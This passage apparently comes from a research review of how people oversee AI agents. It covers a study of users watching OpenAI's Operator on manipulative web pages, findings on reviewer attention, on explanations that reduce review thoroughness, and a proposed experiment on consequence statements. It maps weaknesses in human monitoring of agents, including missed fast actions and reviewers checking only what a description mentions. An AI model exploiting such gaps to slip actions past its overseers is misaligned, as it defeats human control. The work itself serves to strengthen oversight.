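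*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people watching an agent on manipulative web pages. Each of 16 pages contained a "dark pattern", a design that steers people into a choice they might not want, such as a ticked box that shares their data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and, for the other eight, watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, beside a written account of its plan. They could pause the recording, or skip the rest to show that they disagreed.

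Eight people described switching between the plan and the screen, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Several looked only at what the agent selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Real use may divide people's attention more than this study did, because a real agent may not wait while someone works out what it has just done.

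People nevertheless avoided the tricks more often when they watched the agent (85% of the time, averaged over the 16 tasks) than when they worked alone (72%). Tang and colleagues' table shows a higher rate with watching in ten tasks, an equal rate in four and a lower rate in two, although they write that watching helped in 14.

The agent may account for much of the improvement. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 tricks without help, so a person who let the recording play would have done well on those. On the other five tasks, where Operator had paused for confirmation, the average avoidance rate rose from 33% when people worked alone to 54% when they watched the agent.

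Caution explains some of the improvement too. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, so they avoided the trick even if they hadn't noticed it. They reported noticing nothing manipulative slightly more often when watching the agent (66%) than when working alone (59%). Every page contained a trick, so the study can't show how often people would stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

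People almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it. Pausing before consequential actions therefore seems more useful than continuously showing everything the agent does, if the agent or its harness can tell which actions are consequential.

### Whether describing consequences lightens the load

A statement of consequences should help most when a long command or piece of code has few effects. Codex proposed a 160-character command to replace a word, and the command changed only one file. A reviewer who could rely on "Replaces 'hello' in one file and changes nothing else" would have much less to read.

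Other commands are short but have many effects. A one-line `find` command can delete 340 files, and the full list of them is far longer than the command. The reviewer may miss payment records listed at the bottom. Listing files outside the expected folder first would probably help, but results on order are mixed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A reviewer learns little about the effects of a 900-line program change from a list of modified files, because the important effects are changes in how the program responds to different inputs.

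Explanations can also make reviewers less thorough. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, authors had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found almost no defects in those changes. The authors might have noticed and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers might have checked only what the notes mentioned. SmartBear looked at 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because many reviewers disputed the notes or considered other parts of the code. Those responses show that many reviewers were still thinking, but they don't show that the authors had already removed the defects. An agent that writes a description without rechecking its work would add the risk of a less thorough review without the benefit of fixing its own mistakes first.

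No published experiment appears to compare raw commands with statements of consequences under both light and heavy load. The ledger study comes closest, because its tasks varied in length. Unsafe approvals were 12 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the time-ordered log in the 12-step tasks, and 5 points lower in the shorter ones. The ledger may help more when there is more to read, but this 7-point gap is small enough that it could easily be chance.

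A direct test would show each person short and long commands, some as raw text and some as statements of consequences. Half of the commands would be harmful. The harm would have to be visible in both displays, because otherwise the statement would win simply by revealing something that the text left out. The number of effects should vary separately from the length of the text, and the harmful part should appear sometimes early and sometimes late. The result of interest is how much more the statement helps with long commands than with short ones:

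extra help = [d′(statement, long) − d′(raw, long)] − [d′(statement, short) − d′(raw, short)]

Suppose that sensitivity with raw text falls from 1.5 for short commands to 0.7 for long ones, while with statements it falls only from 1.8 to 1.6. Statements then raise sensitivity by 0.3 for short commands and 0.9 for long ones, so the extra help with long commands is 0.6. If sensitivity fell equally with both displays, the extra help would be zero. Statements might still be better at every length, but they wouldn't reduce the sensitivity lost when commands are long.

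If people's sensitivity is around 1.5 and their decisions are independent, a study would need about 80 people judging 48 commands each to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra benefit of 0.5. Researchers could test live watching in the same way by playing recorded sessions at two speeds and showing either the agent's raw actions or a running list of their effects. They would count how often people stopped a harmful action before it finished and how often people interrupted a session where nothing was wrong.
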